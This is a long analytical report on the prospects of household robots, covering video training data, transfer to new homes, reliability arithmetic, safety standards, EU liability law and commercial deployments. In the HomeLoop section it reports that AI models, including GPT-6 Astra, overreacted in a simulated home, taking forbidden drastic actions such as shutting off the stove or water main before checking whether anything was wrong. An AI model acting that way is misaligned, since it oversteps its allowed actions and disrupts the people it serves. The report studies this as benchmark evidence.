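The difference came mostly from Index, a collection of videos that people around the world film of themselves doing ordinary tasks and upload through a phone app. Figure's *Introducing Index* states that every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different settings. By September 2026 the collection was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 1,000 hours roughly every half hour.

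At that pace, Index gains about 2,100 years of video per year and would need 48 years to reach the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate of the data gap. Helix 2.5 is evidence that video is more useful than Goldberg expected, at least for chores that mostly need large movements of the arms and body. Figure did not test small, precise finger movements, and it still needed separate recordings to teach each chore.

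The homes were new to the robot, but the chores weren't rare in its training. Figure says no single test chore makes up more than 1.9% of Index, but 1.9% of one day's uploads would be more than 900 hours. The check for overlapping objects also covered only the chore recordings, so a common toy or towel could have appeared elsewhere in Index. A robot maker would reasonably want its product's training to include common toys, but the result may not carry over to chores that people seldom film.

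Figure also tested whether more video would help. It trained four networks on increasing amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the network's error in predicting the next movement. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the largest run's error to within 0.54% of the total change.

This regular pattern is encouraging for investors because they can use it to estimate what the next round of spending will achieve. But the pattern is in prediction error, while households care about finished chores. Success rates were published only for no Index and the full Index, so we can't tell from them how quickly success rises with data. Success might climb steadily to 90%, or the remaining failures might have causes that more video can't fix, such as the lack of touch.

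An earlier experiment by another company supports the idea that variety matters more than practice on one robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced a network that controlled a two-armed wheeled robot as it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Rivière and Denain report that the training covered about 104 homes, and that the robot did almost as well as one whose network had trained in the test homes. However, the *π0.5* robot often failed on the first try.

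Physical Intelligence then removed parts of the training data to see which ones mattered. All the versions kept about 400 hours of recordings from the same kind of mobile robot:

| Training data | Followed instructions, familiar cases | Succeeded, familiar cases | Followed instructions, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full mixture | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 86% | 82% | 80% |
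| Without the company's older data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

Web data made almost no difference in familiar cases but helped in unfamiliar ones. Recordings from many other homes helped most, even though they came from robots that couldn't move around. Without those recordings, the robot followed only a third of the unfamiliar instructions. The two companies used different robots and different data, yet both found that broad experience from elsewhere let a robot work in a new home. Robot makers can collect that experience once instead of repeating the work for every customer.

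### Chores that are new to the robot

Working in a new home and learning a new chore are different kinds of transfer, and a general household robot must be able to do many chores.

In the "Robot Olympics", Physical Intelligence attempted the household challenges that Benjie Holson had proposed. The company adapted its π0.6 network to each one, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings. The robots completed 52% of attempts on average, and 72% of the steps. The company also adapted an ordinary model trained on images and text, without robot pretraining. That model completed none of the tasks and made only 9% progress, so the robot pretraining was essential.

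Nine hours is very little for a task like turning a key in a lock, but these trials did not take place in unfamiliar homes. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot lined up its key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. The result is better evidence that a company can add chores with little effort than that a customer's robot could do them on arrival.

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a robot model that sometimes combines skills from different tasks to do a new one. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate using an industrial arm, although the company had no recordings of that arm folding anything. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same arm.

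The company's best-known example was a robot that put a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time unaided and 95% of the time when a person guided it through each step. So the network could produce the necessary movements but usually couldn't put them in order by itself. The robot also couldn't make toast from a single command.

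It is also unclear how new the task was. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer. But the company also used the DROID dataset, where The Decoder found a video of a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the sweet potato task. The company concedes that it can hardly be certain which tasks are new when it has so much training data. The same problem affects any claim that a robot has done something it never learned.

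Another approach is to show the robot what to do. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes GEN-1.5, a network from the company Generalist. A person performs an action lasting 3 to 12 seconds with a simple handheld gripper, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in new positions, without retraining. In another test, researchers replaced the brush a robot had learned to sweep blocks with, giving it a banana instead, and the robot used the banana to sweep the blocks into a bowl. If this worked at home, owners could teach their robots small jobs themselves. But a few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot to grip. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the network of something it almost knows already. Some chores, such as making a bed, also take much longer than 12 seconds.

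Businesses still adapt these networks to their own uses. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets customers upload recordings of their own robots, adapt the company's latest network to them and run it over the internet. A company with engineers and one main task can manage this, but few households could do it for every chore.

### Ratings for six household chores

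Trials by individual companies don't show how well robots do housework overall. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots' progress on six household chores for Epoch AI by reviewing the best robot they could find for each. Their scale has five levels: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment.

| Chore | Rating in February 2026 | Main reasons |
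|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans; some transfer to new homes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | π0.5 did every part in new homes, though often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots could load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none did the whole job |
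| Watering plants | Significant limits | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot had taken the bag out of its indoor bin or tied it shut |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots had shown single skills, such as frying meat that a person had already cut |

None of the six chores had reached even pilot deployment. Robots took two to ten times as long as people, but the main obstacle was transferring their skills to unfamiliar homes.

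Results from later in 2026 add support for the two highest ratings but don't clearly justify raising them. Rivière and Denain complained that companies rarely measured transfer, and Figure has now measured it for towels, toys and beds. Sunday's 99.1% is also well above the 95% that Rivière and Denain cite for simple garments. But pilot deployment requires robots to do real work for someone, and Figure's robots did test chores in homes the company had rented.

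The other four ratings still look about right. Helix 2.5 provides no evidence about plants, trash or dirty dishes. Putting a sweet potato in an air fryer falls far short of the cooking standard, which includes making a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learning similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

A robot that works in new rooms may still fail in new situations within the same room. Rivière and Denain give the examples of a nearly full dishwasher and food dried onto a plate, and they found no tests of either. Such variation could matter more than the number of homes in a trial, because a robot enters a new home once, but the kitchen is in a different state every evening.

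The Manifold question described earlier covers six kinds of chore. In late 2026, there was reasonable evidence that robots' skills transferred to unfamiliar homes for parts of two of them, cleaning and laundry. Mistakes in both are mostly harmless.

### Judgement in a simulated home

A robot that works alone also has to decide what to do when something goes wrong. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated house with a robot, residents, cameras and connected devices such as a smoke alarm and a stove.

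In four of the 20 tasks, the smoke alarm goes off. The cause may be a pan of oil that is about to catch fire, a pan already burning, someone cooking normally or a faulty sensor. The AI can look through a camera, send the robot to the kitchen, switch off the stove, contact the resident or call the emergency services. Looking first is sensible but takes time, and the overheating pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm. Each action has a drawback, so the AI can't do well by always choosing the most drastic one.

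OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models, at 61.9%. It fully succeeded in 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. The models tended to overreact, and they failed by doing something forbidden more than twice as often as by missing something necessary. Astra and two other models switched off the stove or the water main before looking at any images, even when nothing was wrong.

A false alarm is probably the better way to fail, because a ruined dinner does less harm than a kitchen fire. But false alarms are much more common than fires in most homes, and owners would soon turn off a robot that kept interrupting their cooking.

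HomeLoop barely tests physical skill, because software plans the robot's route and its hand closes on grasp points already marked on each object. A real robot would make these mistakes of judgement and also drop things. Time does pass with every action in the simulation, a realistic feature that many tests lack. In an older test that ElMallah and colleagues describe, GPT-4 was the best at rescuing objects from simulated fires and floods when the simulation paused for it to think. When the hazards kept spreading while it thought, it did worse on average than a simple set of rules.

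Other simulations cover more chores. For example, BEHAVIOR-1K includes 1,000 everyday household activities, but its homes have no connected devices. HomeLoop's narrower result matters for the order of adoption because better general AI could fix the mistakes it found without new robot hardware or robot data.

### How much robots depend on general AI

Helix 2.5 is good evidence that robots don't need AGI to do physical chores. Helix 02, like most robot foundation models, started from a network pretrained on images and text, but Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it only on Index. It therefore learned to make unfamiliar beds without the general knowledge a language model gets from the web. If household robots had to wait for AGI, a network like this should have failed almost completely.

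Language models may still be useful to robots despite this result. Figure's comparison varied only whether the network had trained on Index, so it doesn't show how well the same network would have done if it had started from a language model. The three chores also required little understanding, because Figure had fixed the goal of each one. A general household robot would have to work out what "clear up before my parents arrive" involves and which things on the table are rubbish.

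Robots probably need some general knowledge for that, as the effect of web data on π0.5 suggests, but they may not need much. The language model inside π0.7 is a small, freely available model from Google with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), and it falls far short of AGI. In the earlier formula, the date on the present trend can therefore come before the AGI date, so robots could come first. The trials don't suggest that this is likely, because there is still much housework that robots can't do.

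More capable AI could still lead to earlier adoption of household robots, either by speeding up robot programming, as in Anthropic's Project Fetch, or by operating robots directly. Grid Robotics reports that within weeks of Astra's release, general-purpose models matched or beat specially trained networks on many robot benchmarks.

Those comparisons are less reliable than they look. Grid Robotics points out that studies testing Astra on the same benchmark differed in the task information they provided and the number of actions they allowed. In a separate project, researchers substantially improved a robot's results by adding a memory of earlier attempts, without changing the planning model or the control network. Some of the recent gains may therefore come from the software around the model. Unlike Figure's test, Project Fetch and these benchmarks didn't measure whether a robot can finish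 chores in homes it has never entered.

A much better AI could have written the code and designed the network for Figure's project faster. It couldn't have made people film their housework any sooner, although it might have needed less footage. The 840 trials probably added little time. If each took ten minutes, including the time to mess up the room again, ten robots could have finished them in two working days. A few hundred trials are enough to measure a success rate near 56%, but finding an error that happens once in 10,000 chores takes far more.

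## How reliable a home robot has to be

A robot that attempts 20 chores a day and succeeds at 95% of them fails once a day on average. At 99% it fails once every five days, and at 99.9% once every 50 days. The 56% success rate of Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes would mean about nine failures a day.

Owners may care more about how often a week passes without a failure. If failures are independent, the chance of such a week is the success rate per chore raised to the power of 140, the number of chores in a week.

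| Success rate per chore | Average time between failures | Chance of a week without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | half a day | almost none |
| 95% | 1 day | 0.1% |
| 99% | 5 days | 24% |
| 99.9% | 50 days | 87% |
| 99.99% | 500 days | 99% |

Twenty chores a day is a guess for a busy family. Someone who lives alone might need five, and would then see a quarter as many failures.

### How steps compound

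Emptying a dishwasher that holds 30 items takes 61 steps, counting one to open the door and two for each item, to pick it up and put it away. If each step works 99% of the time and any failure spoils the chore, the robot finishes the chore with probability 0.99^61, or about 54%. To finish it 95% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/61) per step, or about 99.92%. That allows one failed step in about 1,200, instead of one in 100.

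This model underestimates the robot's success rate because it treats every failure as final. Suppose the robot gets a second try whenever it notices that a step has failed, and the second try also works 99% of the time. If it notices half of its failures, its success rate for the whole chore rises from 54% to 73%. If it notices nine in ten, the rate rises to 94% without any improvement in grasping.

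Over a long run, it matters a lot whether each mistake stops the robot. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. About five napkins must have come out wrong, but nobody had to step in. If each bad fold had ended the run, the robot would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing.

Retries don't fix every failure. A robot whose cameras can't see a clear glass will probably miss it the second time too, and it can't retry with a plate it has broken. An early slip can also make later steps harder, as when a badly placed cup blocks the shelf. But failures often cluster, and if most of them happen on a few bad days, the robot will have more perfect days than the formula predicts.

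### Teaching robots to notice their failures

Recovery depends on noticing the failure, so some researchers work on detecting failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes safeguards added around a trained network. One of them, Sentinel, uses two detectors. The first compares the network's successive predictions of short stretches of movement, which overlap in time. If the overlapping parts disagree sharply, the robot is probably behaving erratically. But a robot can also do the wrong thing steadily, so the second detector uses an AI model that understands images to judge whether the task is progressing. Neither detector needs recordings of earlier failures.

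Agia also develops a planner that estimates how likely each skill is to work after the ones before it. The planner multiplies these estimates, much like the dishwasher calculation, and looks for the sequence with the highest product. A robot with this planner might grip a mug awkwardly because that makes the mug easier to put on the shelf. A third method traces failures back to the human demonstrations that contributed to them, so developers can remove bad examples from the training data.

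A general-purpose AI model can also supervise a robot's network by judging its proposed movements. Researchers at Anthropic found that newer models are better at recognising when a movement will fail, but the robot still did worse with supervision than without it. The best supervisors closed most of that gap and improved results on tasks the network couldn't do alone. For now, this supervision seems more useful for adding new tasks than for making familiar ones more dependable.

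Any supervisor can also stop a robot that was doing fine. If the supervisor halts 5% of the chores that are going well, a robot doing 20 chores a day will stop needlessly about once a day.

Software can't prevent wear. Pei reports that one open-source robot hand, ORCA, ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, and that the maker of another, the Wuji Hand, claims more than 300,000 grasps. If each of 20 daily chores took 30 grasps, a robot would reach 10,000 grasps in 17 days and 300,000 in about 16 months. The ORCA hand might have lasted much longer than its test, but there is little evidence about the long-term durability of robot hands.

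### Whether households tolerate more failure than factories

Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. For homes, Rivière and Denain think a general-purpose robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. They also think households care more about how many kinds of chores a robot can do and whether it copes with change than about its reliability. These are analysts' estimates, and buyers might disagree after living with a robot that fails twice a day.

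Simple arithmetic supports the lower bar. Suppose a chore takes ten minutes by hand and a failure takes twenty minutes to fix. Doing 20 chores by hand takes 200 minutes. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, the owner spends 40 minutes fixing failures and, at a minute per chore, 20 minutes checking the work, for a total of an hour. At a 56% success rate, fixing failures takes 176 minutes and checking brings the total to 196, so the robot saves almost no time.

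Unlike homes, factories and warehouses have trained staff nearby who can help when a robot fails. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks and stows items, calls a person when it can't handle something. A household robot may fail while everyone is out, so its maker might have to provide remote help.

The cost of that help depends heavily on reliability. If an operator needs five minutes to fix each failure, a robot with a 95% success rate needs five minutes of help a day. One operator on an eight-hour shift could look after 96 such robots if their calls never overlapped. At a 56% success rate, the operator could look after only about 11. A maker could therefore run a reasonable service well before its robots reached 99%. A 95% success rate would also just meet the Manifold question's limit, which allows one attempt in 20 to need a person's help.

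A home can generally tolerate more wasted time from a robot than a factory can, but it can't tolerate more injuries, because the people in a home are harder to protect.

### Failures that cause harm

A robot's success rate doesn't show how serious its failures are. Folding a towel badly and leaving a pan on a hot stove each count as one failure, although the towel takes a minute to fix and the pan can burn down the house. The rate also leaves out harm done during a successful task, such as knocking over a toddler while putting every toy in the basket.

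Safety engineers therefore assess protective functions, such as stopping the arm when a sensor detects a person, separately from the robot's main job. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) explains that engineers rate these functions by how often they fail dangerously. The rating also accounts for how severe an injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. A household robot does badly on the last two because it works near people for hours and a small child may not know to move away.

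Most of the tests come from industry. Some check whether a sensor can detect cylinders that stand in for legs and have a covering as dark as black corduroy trousers. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards are written for healthy working adults who have learned about the risks. When their team tried out cleaning and library robots in public places over three years, its safety experts had to adapt the industrial procedures. They need at least as much adaptation for homes, where a robot may encounter a crawling baby, a sleeping dog and a grandparent with a walking frame.

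### Why rare harm is hard to rule out

If harmful events happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for λ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record. That rate is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Showing with 95% confidence that harmful events occur less than once per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of operation without one. One robot would need almost three and a half years of continuous running, but a hundred robots could do it in under two weeks. If one harmful event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. Figure ran 840 trials, which would total 140 hours if each lasted ten minutes. Having no harmful events in that time would only rule out rates above about one per 47 hours.

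If a home robot causes one harmful event every 10,000 hours, a household that runs it for four hours a day would expect one roughly every seven years. But a million such robots would run for a total of four million hours a day and cause about 400 harmful events daily. Regulators might accept that rate for bruises, but they would not accept it for fires.

For the same million robots to average one event a day, the rate would have to fall to one in four million hours. Proving that takes 12 million event-free hours. A thousand test robots running four hours a day would need more than eight years to log those hours, while a million robots in customers' homes would need three days. So the maker can collect the best evidence only after exposing a great many people to the risk.

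The test hours also have to resemble ordinary use. A robot that spends 30,000 hours in tidy, empty flats provides little evidence about homes with toddlers. If the maker replaces the robot's neural network, it can't assume the old record still applies. Testing is also expensive because, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes, someone has to reset the real world after every attempt.

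Makers can reduce the problem by expanding gradually, as robotaxi companies have done, and by studying near misses, which are more common than injuries. They can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. They can also build a light, weak robot with soft arms and keep it away from stoves, so that most of its mistakes can't hurt anyone. This last approach is probably the quickest way into homes, but a robot that can't cook or lift a full laundry basket is less useful and less general.

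### Safety standards for household robots

International standards for robots are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, and they have not kept up with the machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer covered standards or cybersecurity.

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 for personal care robots. The final draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered that draft for formal approval in July 2025, but it had still not been approved in June 2026.

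Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but a humanoid that balances on two legs may then fall on someone. Wheeled robots mostly avoid this problem. A separate ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that must actively keep their balance. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. The draft had reached the committee stage by June 2026.

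According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 expects ISO to publish its safety standard for humanoids around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Franklin considers three years fast for a standard. Makers can sell household humanoids in the meantime, as 1X already does. But they can more easily persuade a cautious regulator or insurer that a robot on a stable wheeled base is safe.

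### The EU's machinery rules

European law is stricter. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must first try to design out hazards, then add protection against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and an emergency stop must not create new risks, which is hard to achieve with a two-legged robot.

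Two of the rules fit general household robots particularly badly. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". That space is easy to specify for a welding arm but not for a robot sold on its ability to do whatever its owner asks. Machines also need a special assessment if they rely on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning for a safety function. A maker could avoid this by using a learned network to control how the robot folds a shirt and simpler, fixed software to stop the arm when necessary.

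The regulation may not cover every household robot. The European Union exempts household appliances intended for domestic use if its rules on low-voltage or radio equipment apply to them. A humanoid sold only for housework might qualify for the exemption, but the same machine sold to hotels would not.

The AI requirements are also unfinished. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that a July 2026 law moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply from January 2027, but makers do not yet have official AI-specific standards under it.

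### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Product liability may influence makers more than standards do, because it can make them pay for injuries. The EU's new liability directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Victims must show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale and the effects of software updates. A robot that was safe when it left the factory could therefore become defective later.

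It's often hard to prove why a neural network moved a robot's arm. The directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that a defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under Germany's version, courts can also order a company to hand over relevant evidence, possibly including a robot's records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports.

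The rules still vary between countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states had written the directive into national law with less than four months left before the deadline. Countries also differ on whether a maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. Germany generally allows this defence, but Finland doesn't. This difference could matter a lot for robots, since some of their worst failures may come from situations that no one thought to test.

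Liability could slow adoption, as a rough calculation shows. At 400 harmful events a day, a million robots would cause 146,000 a year. If the average claim were €10,000, an invented figure, compensation would cost €1,460 per robot per year. That is a lot for a $20,000 machine, so makers would have a strong reason to reduce the rate of harm or restrict the robots' chores before selling them in large numbers.

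### Errors at a computer

AI at a computer makes plenty of mistakes too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in the spring, found that AI agents still failed in roughly one in three attempts. Newer models are better, but people found even the earlier ones useful. A programmer can test the AI's code before releasing it, and a lawyer can read a draft contract and throw it away if it's bad. In both cases the mistake wastes some time, and the AI can try again almost for free.

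Much less housework than computer work can be checked before a mistake does harm. When a robot carries hot soup, for example, the household can't catch a spill in advance. Employers can therefore start using AI for a wide range of work while it is still quite unreliable, but households have to start robots on chores where mistakes are harmless. This is a good reason to expect AI that works at a computer to be adopted sooner than household robots.

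How reliable a machine has to be depends more on the task than on whether the work is done on a computer or in a home. A payment to the wrong account is harder to put right than a toy in the wrong basket, and an AI agent that emails a confidential file can't get it back. One flawed model can also make the same mistake for thousands of companies on the same day. Some work is hard to check even when there is time; for example, a wrong medical opinion can look as convincing as a correct one.

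Checking also limits how much work AI can take over, because the people who review its output are still doing part of the job. For AI to do half of all knowledge work, employers would have to stop checking much of its output, so it would need to be reliable without supervision. Being able to undo mistakes easily therefore speeds up the first use of AI in offices much more than it shortens the rest of the diffusion gap.

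## Robots already at work in homes, factories and streets

A robot can do well in a trial and still fail as a product, because few trials last long enough for parts to wear out or owners to lose interest. Buyers also learn little from trials about how many staff the robot will need once it is at work. Field use is better evidence of all three. By December 2026, robots had worked for years on streets and in warehouses but had done very little work in homes.

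### The 1X NEO

1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid on 28 October 2025. According to The Robot Report, the company described NEO as a personal housekeeper that would fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms. It would start with simpler tasks: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. Software updates would add to its abilities.

1X (2026) reported in April that it had sold its whole first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. This is weaker evidence of demand than it sounds, because a subscriber had to put down only $200 on a $20,000 robot, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

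The company's factory in Hayward, California, began full production the same month, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year. The first ones went to 1X's own laboratory and internal home tests. On 3 November 2026, a year after the launch, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". 1X had thousands of orders, and its chief executive had promised that complete robots would reach homes by the end of the year, but those deliveries had not yet begun. Some employees were using rejected NEO heads, without bodies, to control their televisions by voice.

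Customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027, SMARTmania reports. At first, the robot will do only basic tasks by itself, and 1X will block cooking completely.

For harder jobs, such as getting the house ready for dinner guests, the owner books a session with a remote employee through what 1X calls Expert Mode. The owner gives the employee access to the robot by voice or phone, and lights on its head change colour to show that a person is in control. The recording of the session then helps to train NEO's neural network. Owners who dislike having a stranger look around can mark rooms off limits, but NEO then won't enter or clean them. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a virtual-reality headset.

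Journalists tried NEO around the time of its launch. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot and watched it load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table and fold a sweater. An operator controlled all of these movements, and Компьютерра reports that NEO did practically nothing by itself. SMARTmania reports that in one early test the robot took over a minute to fetch water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment. It also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. When the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* tried NEO, it couldn't pick an object up off the floor.

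These tests are a year old, and 1X may have improved the robot since. They still give a rough idea of what NEO could have done with AGI in control, because a remote operator already has human intelligence. It would have been slow and unsteady. Part of the problem was probably the headset, which gives the operator little sense of touch, and software connected directly to the robot's sensors might do better. But better AI alone would probably not have made the NEO of 2025 a good housekeeper.

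### Other home robots for sale or hire

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, already has paying customers. It brings humanoid robots to their homes to clean and takes them away afterwards. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* booked a visit without at first saying they were a journalist, which makes this a better test than a demonstration arranged for the press. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment and offered another visit. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

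Tau's robots can vacuum and mop without help, according to co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl. Cheap single-purpose robots can do that too. To make a bed or fold laundry, Tau's robots copy the movements of a human pilot. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau plans to phase out its remote technicians around 2028 or 2029.

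Other American companies have made less progress in getting robots into customers' homes. Figure has tested its robots in rented homes, and in February 2026 Rivière and Denain described Sunday's robot as still in early testing. Weave Robotics makes a narrower product, a stationary machine that folds laundry, and remote workers correct it when it gets stuck.

Tesla has repeatedly missed its targets for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that the company would build 10,000 that year. A year later, he put the number at several hundred, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. By October 2026, he was aiming to deliver the first ones to customers in late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk attributed the delay to the robot's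 hands, durability and AI. A better AI model could directly fix only the last of these problems.

Chinese makers deliver far more robots, but few of them do housework. PrimeBOT began delivering its "personal robots" in seven Chinese cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from about $3,000. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the company had built 10,000 by early November. The article quotes analysts who expect such robots to go to homes, shops and schools, but it mentions no household chore that PrimeBOT's robots can do.

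UBTECH designed the U1, a humanoid companion with realistic skin, for older people and people living alone. The company received more than 13,000 orders, but Geekweek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie* reports that only 1,500 to 2,000 robots were likely to reach customers in 2026. Customers placed refundable deposits, and UBTECH hasn't disclosed how many went on to pay in full. The first buyers were businesses, such as car showrooms that use the robot to greet visitors.

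Shipment figures greatly overstate how much work humanoids do. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the total, which implies that about 19,000 were shipped worldwide. Hindustan Times reports that the research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robots shipped in that period were for entertainment, data collection or research. If that share applies to humanoids, fewer than 8,000 were for other purposes. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, thinks buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand robots are actually working.

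### Remote operation as a business

Remote operation can make a robot useful years before the robot can work alone. Remote operation can also be profitable, because the operator can live in a country where wages are much lower than in the customer's. Some companies already employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. A cleaning service that did the same could grow quite large without its robots ever becoming autonomous.

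How far such a business can grow depends on how many robots each operator can serve. If 10,000 NEO owners each booked an hour of remote help a day, they would need 70,000 hours of help a week, or 1,750 operators working 40 hours each. 1X hopes to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and a fleet of 100,000 would need 17,500 operators at the same rate of use. Robots that called for help only when they got stuck would need far fewer.

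The Swiss company Embodied AI sells remote operation as the first stage of automation. A human operator controls its factory humanoid, AIR, at the start of every job, so the robot is useful from its first shift. Embodied AI (2026) states that the robot typically learns to do the task by itself within a month. An operator stays available afterwards for unfamiliar situations. The company was still testing AIR with manufacturers in November 2026, so the one-month figure needs more evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, a month per task is much less attractive in a home with dozens of chores than at a workstation with one.

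Loki Robotics has tried something closer to housework, cleaning on campuses and in offices. Rivière and Denain report that its robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months. That gave unusual situations more time to occur than a short demonstration would, and many of them still required teleoperation. The robot also took about ten times as long as a person to take out the trash.

### Factories, laundries and warehouses

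Robots do better at work when their employer simplifies the job for them. Three deployments illustrate how much simplification this can take:

| Robot and place | Task | Volume | Reliability | Help and adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at a BMW plant | Placing sheet-metal parts for welding | About 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Target above 99% | Added barriers; target of no interventions per shift |
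| DYNA at Monster Laundry | Folding towels | Over 200,000 towels in three months | 99% accepted | Simple, uniform items |
| Vulcan at Amazon warehouses | Picking and stowing goods | Over 500,000 orders by May 2025 | Probably above 99% | People handle what it can't; nobody works beside it |

Figure's robots handled 90,000 parts at BMW's South Carolina plant during 2025, at a rate of about 72 an hour. At 99% accuracy, they would have misplaced 900 parts, or about one every 83 minutes. That error rate may be acceptable where the parts are identical and sensors can detect a bad placement before welding starts. Figure also found that the forearm was the component most likely to break, which a few hundred short trials might never have revealed. It redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

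DYNA's robot worked for ten commercial clients. Its 1% rejection rate amounts to about 2,000 towels, which a laundry can refold. The items it folded varied far less than a family's laundry. For example, it didn't have to turn sleeves the right way out or match socks. Rivière and Denain consider its record good evidence that robots can keep folding uniform items for months.

Vulcan has to handle much more varied objects, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed, but it is an arm fixed in place. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses, and workers deal with the rest. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers on its own, but an employee has to bring it to the right container first.

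Humanoids are supposed to need fewer of these adjustments because they can use spaces designed for people, but so far this has not brought them many customers. Agility Robotics' Digit, which moves plastic containers in warehouses, has one of the longest records. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that, by Agility's own count, Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine facilities, equal to about 32 years of full-time work by one person.

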